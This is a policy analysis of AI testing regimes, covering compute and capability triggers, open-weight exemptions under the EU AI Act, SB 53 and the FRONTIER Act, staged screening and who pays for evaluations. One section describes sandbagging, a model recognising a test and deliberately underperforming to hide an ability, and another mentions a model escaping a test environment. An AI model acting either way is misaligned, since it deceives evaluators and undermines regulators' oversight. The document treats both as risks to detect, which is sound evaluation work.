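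Developers' own estimates of their models' abilities may be too high because they rely on public benchmarks, whose questions can end up in training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%.

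*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, covers hacking in particular. Irregular has a set of long attack scenarios that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some of them in early 2026, and K3 has since solved some too. This also implies that K3 lags the closed models by several months, though it may not match them on the remaining scenarios.

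All these lags are much shorter than compute alone would suggest. At the growth rates in the previous section, a developer using 10^25 operations, a hundredth of the leaders' compute, would be about 20 months behind. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about that much and was about eight months behind. At those rates, that lag corresponds to a sixth of the leaders' effective compute, so DeepSeek would have gotten about 16 times as much out of each operation as the leaders did. The real advantage is probably smaller, since the leading models of April 2026 may have used less than 10^27 operations. DeepSeek may also have learned from other companies' models.

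### Whether a model months behind adds risk

There is a reasonable argument for not requiring tests of these models. If the public has had access to an ability through a closed model for six months, an open model that matches it gives attackers little they couldn't already get. Defenders have also had six months to prepare, and officials can use tests of the leading models to predict what the followers will soon be able to do. When the agencies tested Kimi K3, four publicly released closed models had already completed "The Last Ones", and the best of them completed it much more reliably than Kimi K3.

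The argument assumes that attackers could use the closed model freely, but often they can't. Its developer can refuse dangerous requests and ban people who keep making them. In Moonshot's own coding benchmark, which includes some cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked 10 of 80 tasks. CAISI and UK AISI measured the US models' full hacking ability only with outer safeguards switched off, and the public doesn't get those versions. K3 could be months behind the leading models in ability and still be more useful to an attacker, because it may do things that they won't do for an ordinary customer.

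A lag of six months also helps only where defenders can act within six months. A software company can often fix a known vulnerability in weeks, although many customers take longer to install the fix. Developing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes years. If a leading model became able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, its developer could restrict that ability at once. But when an open model caught up four to eight months later, nobody could restrict it, and biological defences would have hardly improved.

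The argument also does not cover abilities in which the smaller developer is ahead. Evo 2 is a specialised model, and the tests that OpenAI or Anthropic run on their chatbots are of little use for judging what it can do with a genome. Even among general-purpose models, one that trails the leaders can be closer to them in a dangerous skill than in general ability, as GLM-5.2 was in hacking.

The case for exempting a trailing model is strongest when closed models already offer the same help with few restrictions and defences improve quickly. Somebody has to measure the model's abilities to know whether those conditions hold, and a short test of its dangerous abilities would be enough to start.

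### Developers outside the legislators' reach

Even a law with the right trigger might not get a Chinese developer to test its model. The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Z.ai, 3% of 2025 revenue is about $3 million, so the €15 million limit would apply. If the company had no offices or assets in Europe and refused to pay, the Commission would have few ways to collect the fine. The threat of restricting access to the EU market is also weaker against a company that gives its model away than against one with paying customers there.

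The FRONTIER Act may also fail to count some foreign spending. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives counts AI development spending "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". American law generally understands foreign commerce as trade between the United States and other countries. A Chinese developer could therefore argue that its payments to a data centre in China don't count, and that it has spent far less than $1 billion. US officials would also find it hard to check the accounts or training compute of a company that didn't cooperate.

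All five general-purpose models in the table are Chinese, so they are poor evidence about American start-ups, which state and federal laws can reach most easily. An American company with a similar model would have the same exemptions, but courts could reach its offices, bank accounts and staff. A lower compute threshold would therefore lead to more testing by American developers than by DeepSeek or Moonshot.

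Government testing may be the more practical option for foreign developers. CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to download and test GLM-5.2. The agencies had to test K3 within the limits of Moonshot's hosted service until the company published the model's parameters. If a foreign developer never publishes a model's parameters, outside testers will have only the access the developer gives them.

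## How the laws treat openly released model weights

The EU AI Act exempts openly released models from duties to keep records and appoint a representative, but not from the duty to test. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no open-weight exemption. The Trump administration's voluntary review of new models before release has the broadest exemption. It reportedly leaves out American open-weight models, however capable they are.

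### What the EU exemption removes

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four open-source exemptions. Two of them, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), concern general-purpose models and together remove three duties.

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets two of these duties. A developer must normally keep technical documentation, including its testing methods and results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and can't do. The other duty applies only to developers outside the EU, which must appoint a representative there. Under *Article 54*, a representative who believes the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office immediately.

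| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
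| Evaluate the model and try to make it misbehave | No | No | Yes |

Lawmakers reasoned that a developer who publishes a model's parameters and design has already been fairly transparent. The European Commission's *Recital 104* adds that this isn't enough to excuse a model with systemic risk. That seems right, since publishing the parameters lets outsiders inspect the model but doesn't make it any less capable of hacking. The same recital explains that two duties still apply to every open model because the parameters reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

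### What counts as open source

Many open-weight models don't qualify. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and pass on the model, and the developer must publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

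- a restriction to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on passing the model on;
- a requirement to get a further licence above a certain number of users;
- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

A licence can still require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. It can also prohibit dangerous uses, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups.

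The model must also be free of charge, and the Commission interprets this strictly. A model does not qualify if academics get it free but businesses pay, or if people can use it only on the developer's own website, alongside advertisements. Collecting users' personal data generally counts as a charge too, unless the developer needs the data purely for security. Optional paid services are allowed, so a company can publish its model's parameters and also sell a hosted version.

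Uploading a model to a public repository for the first time counts as placing it on the EU market. The developer that uploads it has the legal duties, not the company running the repository.

A developer can avoid EU duties for a model by clearly excluding the EU from the places where people may use it. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company takes on the developer's duties. This could be difficult for a small European firm that downloads a model with systemic risk, because it would have to evaluate a model it didn't train, without the original developer's records.

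### One model below 10^25 and one above

DeepSeek-V3 used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk. If its licence meets the Commission's conditions, DeepSeek needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. It has until 2 August 2027 to produce them, because V3 was on the market before the rules began to apply in August 2025.

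A closed model the size of V3 would also have had no testing duty, so the exemption doesn't deprive the public of a safety test. The lack of a required EU representative may matter more, because DeepSeek is in China, where the Commission would struggle to enforce a fine. Under the exemption, nobody in the EU has to answer for the model or warn the AI Office about a breach.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is presumed to pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of such models must comply with every obligation, even if the models are open-source. Meta therefore has to evaluate Llama unless it rebuts the presumption. Llama's licence would not qualify as open-source anyway, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta.

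Meta released Llama in July 2024, so its deadline is also August 2027. By then people will have been downloading the model for three years. A test that late could still inform the public, but it would do little to contain a dangerous ability.

Crossing 10^25 FLOP adds more duties for an open-source developer than for a closed one, because the closed developer already has to keep technical documentation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so close to this threshold that a little more training would take its developer from the two duties that apply to open-source models below it to the full set.

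Open weights also let outsiders merge models, which makes the Commission's guidelines harder to apply. The compute used to train the original models counts towards the merged model's total, so merging two open models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would produce one of at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. But merging takes so little compute that whoever does it would not normally count as a new developer under the one-third rule, so it is unclear who, if anyone, would have to test the merged model.

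### SB 1047 and models outside the developer's control

California's SB 1047 would have applied to open and closed models alike. Open-source developers had two main objections. Early versions required a developer to be able to shut its model down, which is impossible for copies on computers it doesn't control. Developers also feared that they would be responsible for what other people did after modifying their models.

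Wiener amended the bill in 2024. The final text limited both the shutdown duty and incident reporting on modified versions to copies that the developer controlled. It also made anyone who fine-tuned a covered model responsible for the new version if the fine-tuning was heavy enough. The amended bill reserved a seat on the Board of Frontier Models for someone from the open-source community.

These changes dealt well with the shutdown problem but only partly with the other objection, because the original developer still had to take reasonable care that smaller modifications would not lead to a critical harm. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect customers' data and refuse suspicious jobs, but it can't do either once it has published the weights.

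Opponents therefore argued that the bill could stop companies from releasing the weights of their most advanced models. It might well have done so for a model that became seriously dangerous after a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning, but keeping those weights private would have been a reasonable precaution. A developer whose tests found no such danger could still have released its model's weights.

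### The state laws and the federal bills

SB 53 treats open and closed models the same and relies on its thresholds to exempt small projects. Llama 3.1 405B, the DeepSeek models and almost certainly Kimi K3 are below its compute threshold, so the law has so far had little effect on open models.

Its drafters also avoided the shutdown dispute. Under the July 2025 version, developers would have had to say whether they could promptly shut down copies of a model, but only copies under their control. The final law requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased parameters, and this requirement does not cover parameters they have already published.

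New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same design, and neither appears to exempt open weights. A developer above both thresholds would have the same duties whether or not it released its model's weights.

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption either, but it does deal with open release. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deploying it. The bill also lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", if the release makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The developer must publish a report on any such modification by the time it takes effect.

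If the bill had covered Kimi K3, Moonshot would have had to file one report when it first offered the model as a hosted service and probably another when it released the weights, which it planned to do 11 days later. A second report makes sense because a model can be safe enough behind a company's filters and too dangerous without them. But a smaller developer does not need a risk framework, so it could leave both reports empty.

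The bill's emergency orders could also apply to open releases. The Secretary of Commerce may restrict particular "channels of access", so an order could forbid a company to publish a model's weights but let it keep running its hosted service. An order issued after publication would do much less, because it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded a copy would normally be free to keep using it.

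It is less clear how Anthropic's AEGIS draft would treat open weights, because published accounts focus on its compute threshold and outside evaluators. An open-weight exemption would matter more in AEGIS than in the FRONTIER Act, since Llama 3.1 405B and probably Kimi K3 were trained with more than 10^25 operations.

The FRONTIER Act may change before Congress votes on it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so states could require more testing before an open release. The July text would make that difficult because it bars states from requiring disclosure or outside checks.

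### The White House review

The clearest exemption from testing for open-weight models is in a voluntary US scheme, not a law. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that provides for voluntary government testing of powerful models before release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the guidelines exempt US companies' open-weight models and that the White House has no plans to publish the guidelines. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption, after officials met technology companies on 4 August.

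*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports, based on unnamed sources, that the government asks to review a model only if it is American, closed and among the best at hacking, as measured by benchmarks. Companies can legally refuse, but executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if somebody later found a safety problem.

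This is the wrong way round for safety. If a company builds a model that is exceptionally good at hacking and keeps it private, the government asks to test it, and the company can fix whatever the testers find. If the company plans to publish the model's parameters, the government doesn't ask, even though a test before publication is its last chance to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

The exemption doesn't depend on the developer's size either. Ramkumar names Nvidia, the world's leading AI chipmaker, among the companies whose open models are exempt, even though Nvidia can afford a safety test.

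### Whether open developers deserve an exemption

One argument for leniency is that open models get more outside scrutiny. Researchers can examine an open model's internal workings, repeat each other's tests and keep studying a version that its developer has abandoned. But nearly all of this scrutiny comes after release, and no one is required to do it. Volunteers may study a popular model's political bias and never check whether it can help someone build a biological weapon. Outside scrutiny is therefore a better argument for lighter reporting after release than for skipping tests before it.

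Another argument is that many open developers are small and earn nothing from their models. This has some force at the EU threshold, where the hypothetical $3 million testing programme would add 43% to the cost of a $7 million training run, a far larger share than at the US threshold.

Openness is a poor way to identify developers who need help. An exemption for open models would excuse Meta and Nvidia while giving nothing to a small company with a closed model. A government could instead offer small developers free testing, or accept a shorter test from them.

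Supporters of open models also worry about competition with China. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, argues that Chinese developers have become the default source of open-weight models. Any company with servers can host such a model, and competition between hosts pushes prices down towards the cost of computing. If US testing rules discouraged American releases, users might choose Chinese models that no US law had required anyone to test.

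The Manhattan Institute still wants capable open-weight models tested before release. It proposes giving leading American companies some protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish such models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute concedes that only a narrow range of models may be both good enough to compete with the Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

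The main argument for more testing is that publishing the weights removes most of the safeguards a developer could otherwise apply after release. Only the refusals trained into the model remain, and a user can remove those cheaply.

This affects the kind of test as well as its timing. Evaluators can reasonably test a hosted model as a whole service, including its filters, but a model that passes that test could still fail the one needed for an open release. For an open release, evaluators should switch off the filters, train away the refusals and see what the model can do after some cheap fine-tuning, because attackers will do the same.

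A developer might argue that its release adds little risk because similar open models already exist. This can be true, but showing that the new model is no more dangerous than the old ones requires a test. The FRONTIER Act is also ambiguous about whether this argument would work. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons that is "not publicly available", which might exclude help that anyone can get from an existing open model. But a separate exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source *other than* a foundation model. That limit suggests that Congress wouldn't accept the existence of one dangerous open model as an excuse for releasing another.

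### Exempting developers from records or from tests

An exemption from documentation does less damage than an exemption from testing. A developer that tests its model but keeps no file for the AI Office may still find a dangerous ability before publishing. Officials can also recover some of the missing information by downloading the model and testing it themselves. If nobody tests the model before release, officials may discover the same ability only after thousands of people have copies.

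Documentation still matters, partly because outside tests can't replace all of it. A tester could find that Evo 2 performs poorly on human viruses without learning that its developers left those viruses' genomes out of the training data, or how easily further training might improve its performance.

The EU exemption also makes it harder for the Commission to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. Designation requires evidence of what the model can do, and the developer's test results would be an easy place to start. The Commission can still demand information from an open-source developer, which has a general duty to cooperate, but the developer doesn't need to have a file ready. The Commission therefore has less evidence about open models, which it can't recall once their weights are released.

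Lawmakers could fix this without restoring all the paperwork by requiring open-source developers to state, on the day they publish a model, which dangerous abilities they tested for and what they found. A developer that had tested nothing could comply by saying so in one sentence, and the AI Office would then know which models to download first.

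## Tying duties to measured capability

A trigger based on measured capability could cover models like GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which are below the compute thresholds in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The main difficulty is that a developer has to test its model to find out whether the law requires a test.

### A cheap screen before the full test

Lawmakers can reduce this circularity by splitting the test in two. Every developer in a broad group runs a short, mostly automated screen. Only a developer whose model does worryingly well on it must then pay for a full expert evaluation.

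In a hypothetical year, developers release 200 models, 10 of them hazardous. The screen correctly classifies 90% of the hazardous models and 90% of the harmless ones.

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Flagged for a full evaluation | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 171 | 172 |

The law would require 28 full evaluations instead of 200. If a full evaluation costs $3 million, the figure assumed earlier for a testing programme, and a screen costs $50,000, the total cost is $94 million instead of $600 million. About two-thirds of the flagged models are harmless, and the screen misses one hazardous model.

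Officials could make the screen more cautious. If it caught 99% of hazardous models but also flagged 30% of harmless ones, it would miss about one hazardous model every ten years instead of one a year. It would also send about 67 models a year for full evaluation, which would cost another $117 million.

The 90% figure is the least certain part of the example. To measure a screen's accuracy, a regulator has to know which models are hazardous, so it must fully test some that the screen passed. If it picked 10 of the 172 unflagged models at random, it would have only a 6% chance of finding the one hazardous model among them. Random checks would still expose a screen that failed far more often than its designers claimed.

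Regulators also need a way to decide which developers must run the screen, since screening every hobbyist's project would be excessive. Heim and Koessler would use training compute for this. The threshold could be much lower than today's, because a developer included unnecessarily would pay only for a screen. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would almost certainly have covered all six models in the earlier comparison, provided it also applied to specialised models like Evo 2. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, a training run of that size costs about $700,000, so a $50,000 screen would add about 7%.

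Better algorithms would erode this threshold too. If they become three times as efficient each year, as assumed earlier, training a model as good as Kimi K2 would take only about 10^24 FLOP a year after Kimi K2. The screen should therefore also include models below the threshold that score highly on public benchmarks. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced models, has a similar safeguard that would let officials review models planned for slightly less compute than its threshold.

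### No more than a year behind the best

One kind of capability trigger compares a model with other models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits for developers of frontier AI. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of benchmarks. They prefer this definition to one based on compute or research spending because they see capability as more directly related to risk.

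In practice, a model would qualify if it at least matched the best scores of a year earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 were less than a year behind the leading US models, so they would qualify on performance. The paper focuses on models with private parameters because auditors face different problems with open ones, but a legislature could apply the definition to both.

The definition would not cover Evo 2, because it isn't a general-purpose model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a specialised model may be dangerous even if it scores poorly on general ability. They suggest that a rule could set several thresholds, one for general ability and others for particular risks, and cover any model that meets at least one.

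A capability threshold that rises as the best models improve has the same weakness as a relative compute threshold. A model as capable as today's best would be exempt in a little over a year, however dangerous it was.

The number of covered models would also depend on the pace of progress. Brundage and colleagues warn that a slowdown would leave very few in scope, because a year's progress would then amount to a small gap in scores. That seems right for the early part of a slowdown, but if the leaders stalled for long enough, their followers would catch up and the number would rise again.

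A rule of this kind makes most sense as a way of studying unfamiliar models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that US chemicals law does something similar by requiring a company to get a licence before making a "new" chemical, meaning one that isn't on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. An AI law could likewise cover a model until regulators understood what models like it could do.

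### Fixed danger lines

A hazard rule applies to any model that can do a specific dangerous thing, even if many other models can do it too. Executive Order 14110 contained a definition of this kind alongside its better-known compute threshold. It covered models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards. However, the order based its reporting duties on compute figures until the Commerce Department could write detailed criteria.

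Companies have more experience with hazard rules than governments do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies published by that December. Several describe the point at which help with biological weapons calls for stronger safeguards:

| Company | Who the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon, and use it |
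| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon |
| Magic | A non-expert | Synthesise a viable pandemic agent |
| Microsoft | Someone with moderate skills, such as a science degree | Develop and deliver a known weapon |

A model could cross one of these thresholds and not another, even though they look alike. For example, telling a novice how to make a known toxin is easier than guiding them through making a pandemic virus. A law would need a single standard, and somebody would have to turn it into questions and tasks with a pass mark.

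A capability-based rule would also have to set a baseline for measuring how much a model helps an attacker. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft compares its model with what people can already get, including existing open-weight models. Because Microsoft's approach measures one release at a time, a series of models could together make an attack much easier without any one of them adding enough to cross the line. A baseline fixed at 2021 avoids this, though the rule may eventually cover models that make little practical difference.

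A hazard test can find only the dangers its designers thought of. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for using compute as the main trigger and capability tests to adjust the compute threshold over time. This is a good argument for keeping a compute trigger for the largest models, but a weak one for relying on compute alone, because smaller models would then go untested even for known dangers.

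Company policies also don't cover some of the developers that matter most here. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six organisations that had not published a policy despite signing an international commitment to do so. They include Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

### Staged rules already in use

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) shows how a company can combine these methods. If a model falls under a frontier AI law such as the EU Act or SB 53, Microsoft benchmarks it in areas such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and planning. These tests take place during and after pre-training, after later training and before release, then at least every six months. A model that performs at the frontier gets a deeper assessment, in which testers try to draw out its dangerous abilities and rate each one as low, medium, high or critical.

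Microsoft starts with general ability because it considers this the most useful early warning at present, and it plans to move towards direct tests for hazards as those tests improve. The first stage of its screen depends largely on the legal triggers, so Microsoft may never screen a dangerous model that is too cheap to meet them.

The EU has a staged process too, but only for models the AI Act already classifies as posing systemic risk. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers run light evaluations at chosen points, such as after a certain amount of training compute, and investigate further if the results are worrying. They must still complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, whatever the light evaluations show.

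The Code lets a developer skip the expensive step of independent outside evaluation for a given risk if its model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on suitable light benchmarks and shows no other sign of greater danger. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025.

This shortcut favours established companies. A developer must know the reference model in detail, and the Code assumes that developers know their own earlier models well enough. A new company has no earlier models. It could use another developer's open-weight model if it had enough information about it, but most developers don't publish that much. The shortcut is also generous in allowing any model from before July 2025, even if nobody has ever tested that model for the risk in question.

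### Weak tests make models look safe

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester set up the test badly. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. Testers may rewrite the instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser, let it reason for longer or train it further on similar tasks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability means little unless it describes these conditions. It cites Apollo Research, a testing organisation, which observed that models that fail without tools often succeed when testers set them up better.

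The number of attempts also affects whether a test detects a capability. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a tester would have a 90% chance of seeing no success in one attempt and a 35% chance of seeing none in ten. It would take 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. A developer that wanted to keep its model's measured capability below a threshold could therefore stop testing early.

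Refusals can also hide a model's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked some of the tasks in Moonshot's coding benchmark. Counting those tasks as failures would lower the model's score by up to 12.5 percentage points, though a blocked task doesn't show whether the model could have completed it.

The law can set a minimum standard of effort for testing. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires testers to match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model. Under the Code, testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and 20 business days is a suitable length for most evaluations.

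Company promises on elicitation are less consistent. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR examined included one, and Magic and xAI set capability thresholds without committing to elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% for elicitation because the developer listed sensible techniques but never showed that they would match an attacker's efforts.

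A light screen can't meet the Code's standard for elicitation without taking as much work as the full evaluation. Its threshold for flagging a model should therefore be low enough to allow for weak elicitation. A screen for hacking, for instance, could flag models that get halfway through an attack, not only those that finish it.

### Models that behave differently under test

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues expect this to become more likely as AI systems grow more capable. Compute triggers don't have this problem, because a model can't change the number of operations its developer used to train it.

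A light screen is especially vulnerable because a model that hides an ability there never reaches the thorough tests. Evaluators can look for inconsistent scores. If a model does very well in chemistry and advanced biology but fails every question about pathogens, they should find out why. The cause may be innocent, as with the viruses missing from Evo 2's training data. If they find no innocent cause, they can train the model briefly on the suspicious tasks, which may bring out a hidden ability, and examine its internal workings and written reasoning.

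Even with these measures, screening may still miss a model that is good at hiding its capabilities. This is one reason to keep a compute presumption, under which the largest models would get a full evaluation even if they scored poorly on the screening test.

### Aiming below the line

Developers might also try to keep their models just below the capability threshold, but some ways of doing so serve the law's purpose. For example, a company might remove dangerous biology from its training data and so produce a model that can't help make a weapon. By contrast, a developer under a compute trigger can stay below the threshold by training more efficiently and still produce a model with the dangerous ability.

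It is harmful to train a model to fail a known test while it keeps the ability being tested. Testers can make this harder by keeping the questions secret and changing them often. They can also retest a model after release, and anyone can retest an open-weight model. A law could then punish a developer whose declared results were far below what outsiders found.

Under a relative rule, a developer could also hold a model back until it is more than a year behind. Few companies would do this, because customers have little reason to pay for an old model. The bigger risk is that a developer picks benchmarks that make its model look older than it is, so the regulator should choose the benchmarks.

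### Tests that wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so its scores no longer distinguish between them. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost the same on CAISI's public science questions but very differently on its private programming test. A regulator that relied on the science questions alone would have concluded that the two models were about equally capable.

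Even hard tests may soon become too easy. By the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 could solve some of Irregular's hacking scenarios, which no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. Microsoft tries to avoid this problem by screening only with benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%.

Saturation, when the leading models all score near the top of a test, is a bigger problem for a relative rule than for a hazard rule. To know whether a model is a year behind, a regulator needs tests that still distinguish this year's models from last year's. A hazard test only has to show whether a model is near or past a dangerous level of capability. Once every leading model can complete a simulated attack on a company network, a regulator can still use that test to identify which smaller models can do the same.

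The law needs a way to replace tests that no longer work, and the US process for changing regulations is slow. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says can take from several months to several years. US export controls on supercomputers had this problem in the 1990s. They defined a supercomputer by its speed, and officials had to keep raising the speed threshold as ordinary computers improved. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

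Congress could avoid this by writing the dangerous ability into the law and explicitly letting an agency choose and replace the tests, with a shorter comment period. Explicit permission matters more since the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. If a statute said only "advanced capabilities", a developer could challenge the agency's choice of benchmark in court.

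### Planning a training run

Predictability is the best argument for compute, revenue and spending triggers. Brundage and colleagues admit that these proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, and think this helps explain why laws use them. A company planning a $10 million training run wants to know whether it will also have to spend $3 million on testing.

Staging makes the uncertainty easier to manage but doesn't remove it. The company would know from the start that it had to pay for a screen. In the hypothetical year above, 28 of 200 models go on to a full evaluation, so an average developer would face a 14% chance of having to pay for one, or an expected cost of $420,000. A developer could improve on that estimate by testing its model partway through training, as Microsoft does.

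Regulators could help by fixing the tests and pass marks for some time. A developer that started training in March 2027 might be judged by that month's rules even if they changed before release, much as SB 1047 would have used computing prices from the start of a training run. But a newly discovered danger might then not count for models already in training. A separate emergency power, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, could deal with such cases.

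### Who pays when the developer is small

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a developer's ability to bear scrutiny tends to grow with its compute, so compliance costs are a small share of its spending. A capability trigger breaks this link because it can cover models that are cheap to train. A $3 million evaluation would have added 54% to the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run. At Heim and Koessler's price, Evo 2 cost about $1.5 million to train, half the cost of the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups unable to undergo even a basic audit might decide not to launch a product.

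The usual way to spare small companies the cost of testing is to exempt them, but then nobody tests their models. A law could instead require tests based on how dangerous a model is, and use the developer's finances only to determine who pays.

The law could scale the bill to the developer's means, for example by capping each developer's contribution at 1% of its AI spending in the previous year. A company that spent $300 million or more would pay the full $3 million. One that spent $20 million would pay $200,000, and a public fund would pay the other $2.8 million. Spending is a better measure than revenue because a revenue-based cap would let Firm B, which has no sales but a $1.5 billion annual budget, pay nothing. All developers should still face the same test, because an easier one for small developers would cost less but be more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

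Developers could also share a screening service. One organisation would write the questions, keep them secret and run them on everyone's models, so no start-up would have to hire biologists to design a test. It could also provide a properly isolated environment for hacking tests. Even OpenAI had a model escape from a test environment, and a small company may have weaker controls. But a mistake in the shared test would affect every model, and an organisation holding many unreleased models would attract thieves.

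Governments could pay for the tests themselves. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while CAISI has far less. The $94 million bill in the hypothetical year would use up roughly all of UK AISI's annual budget. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, so staff may be harder to find than money.

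The money could come from a levy on the largest developers. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of 10^27 operations costs about $700 million, so a 1% levy on ten such runs would raise $70 million, about three-quarters of the bill. Large companies would object, with some justification, to paying for their competitors' tests, although they also benefit if no small developer causes a disaster that turns the public against AI.

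A levy would also make testers less dependent on the companies they judge. Brundage and colleagues compare the danger of company-paid audits to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They list insurers, regulators and industry levies as other sources of money, but recommend none because there is little evidence on which works best.
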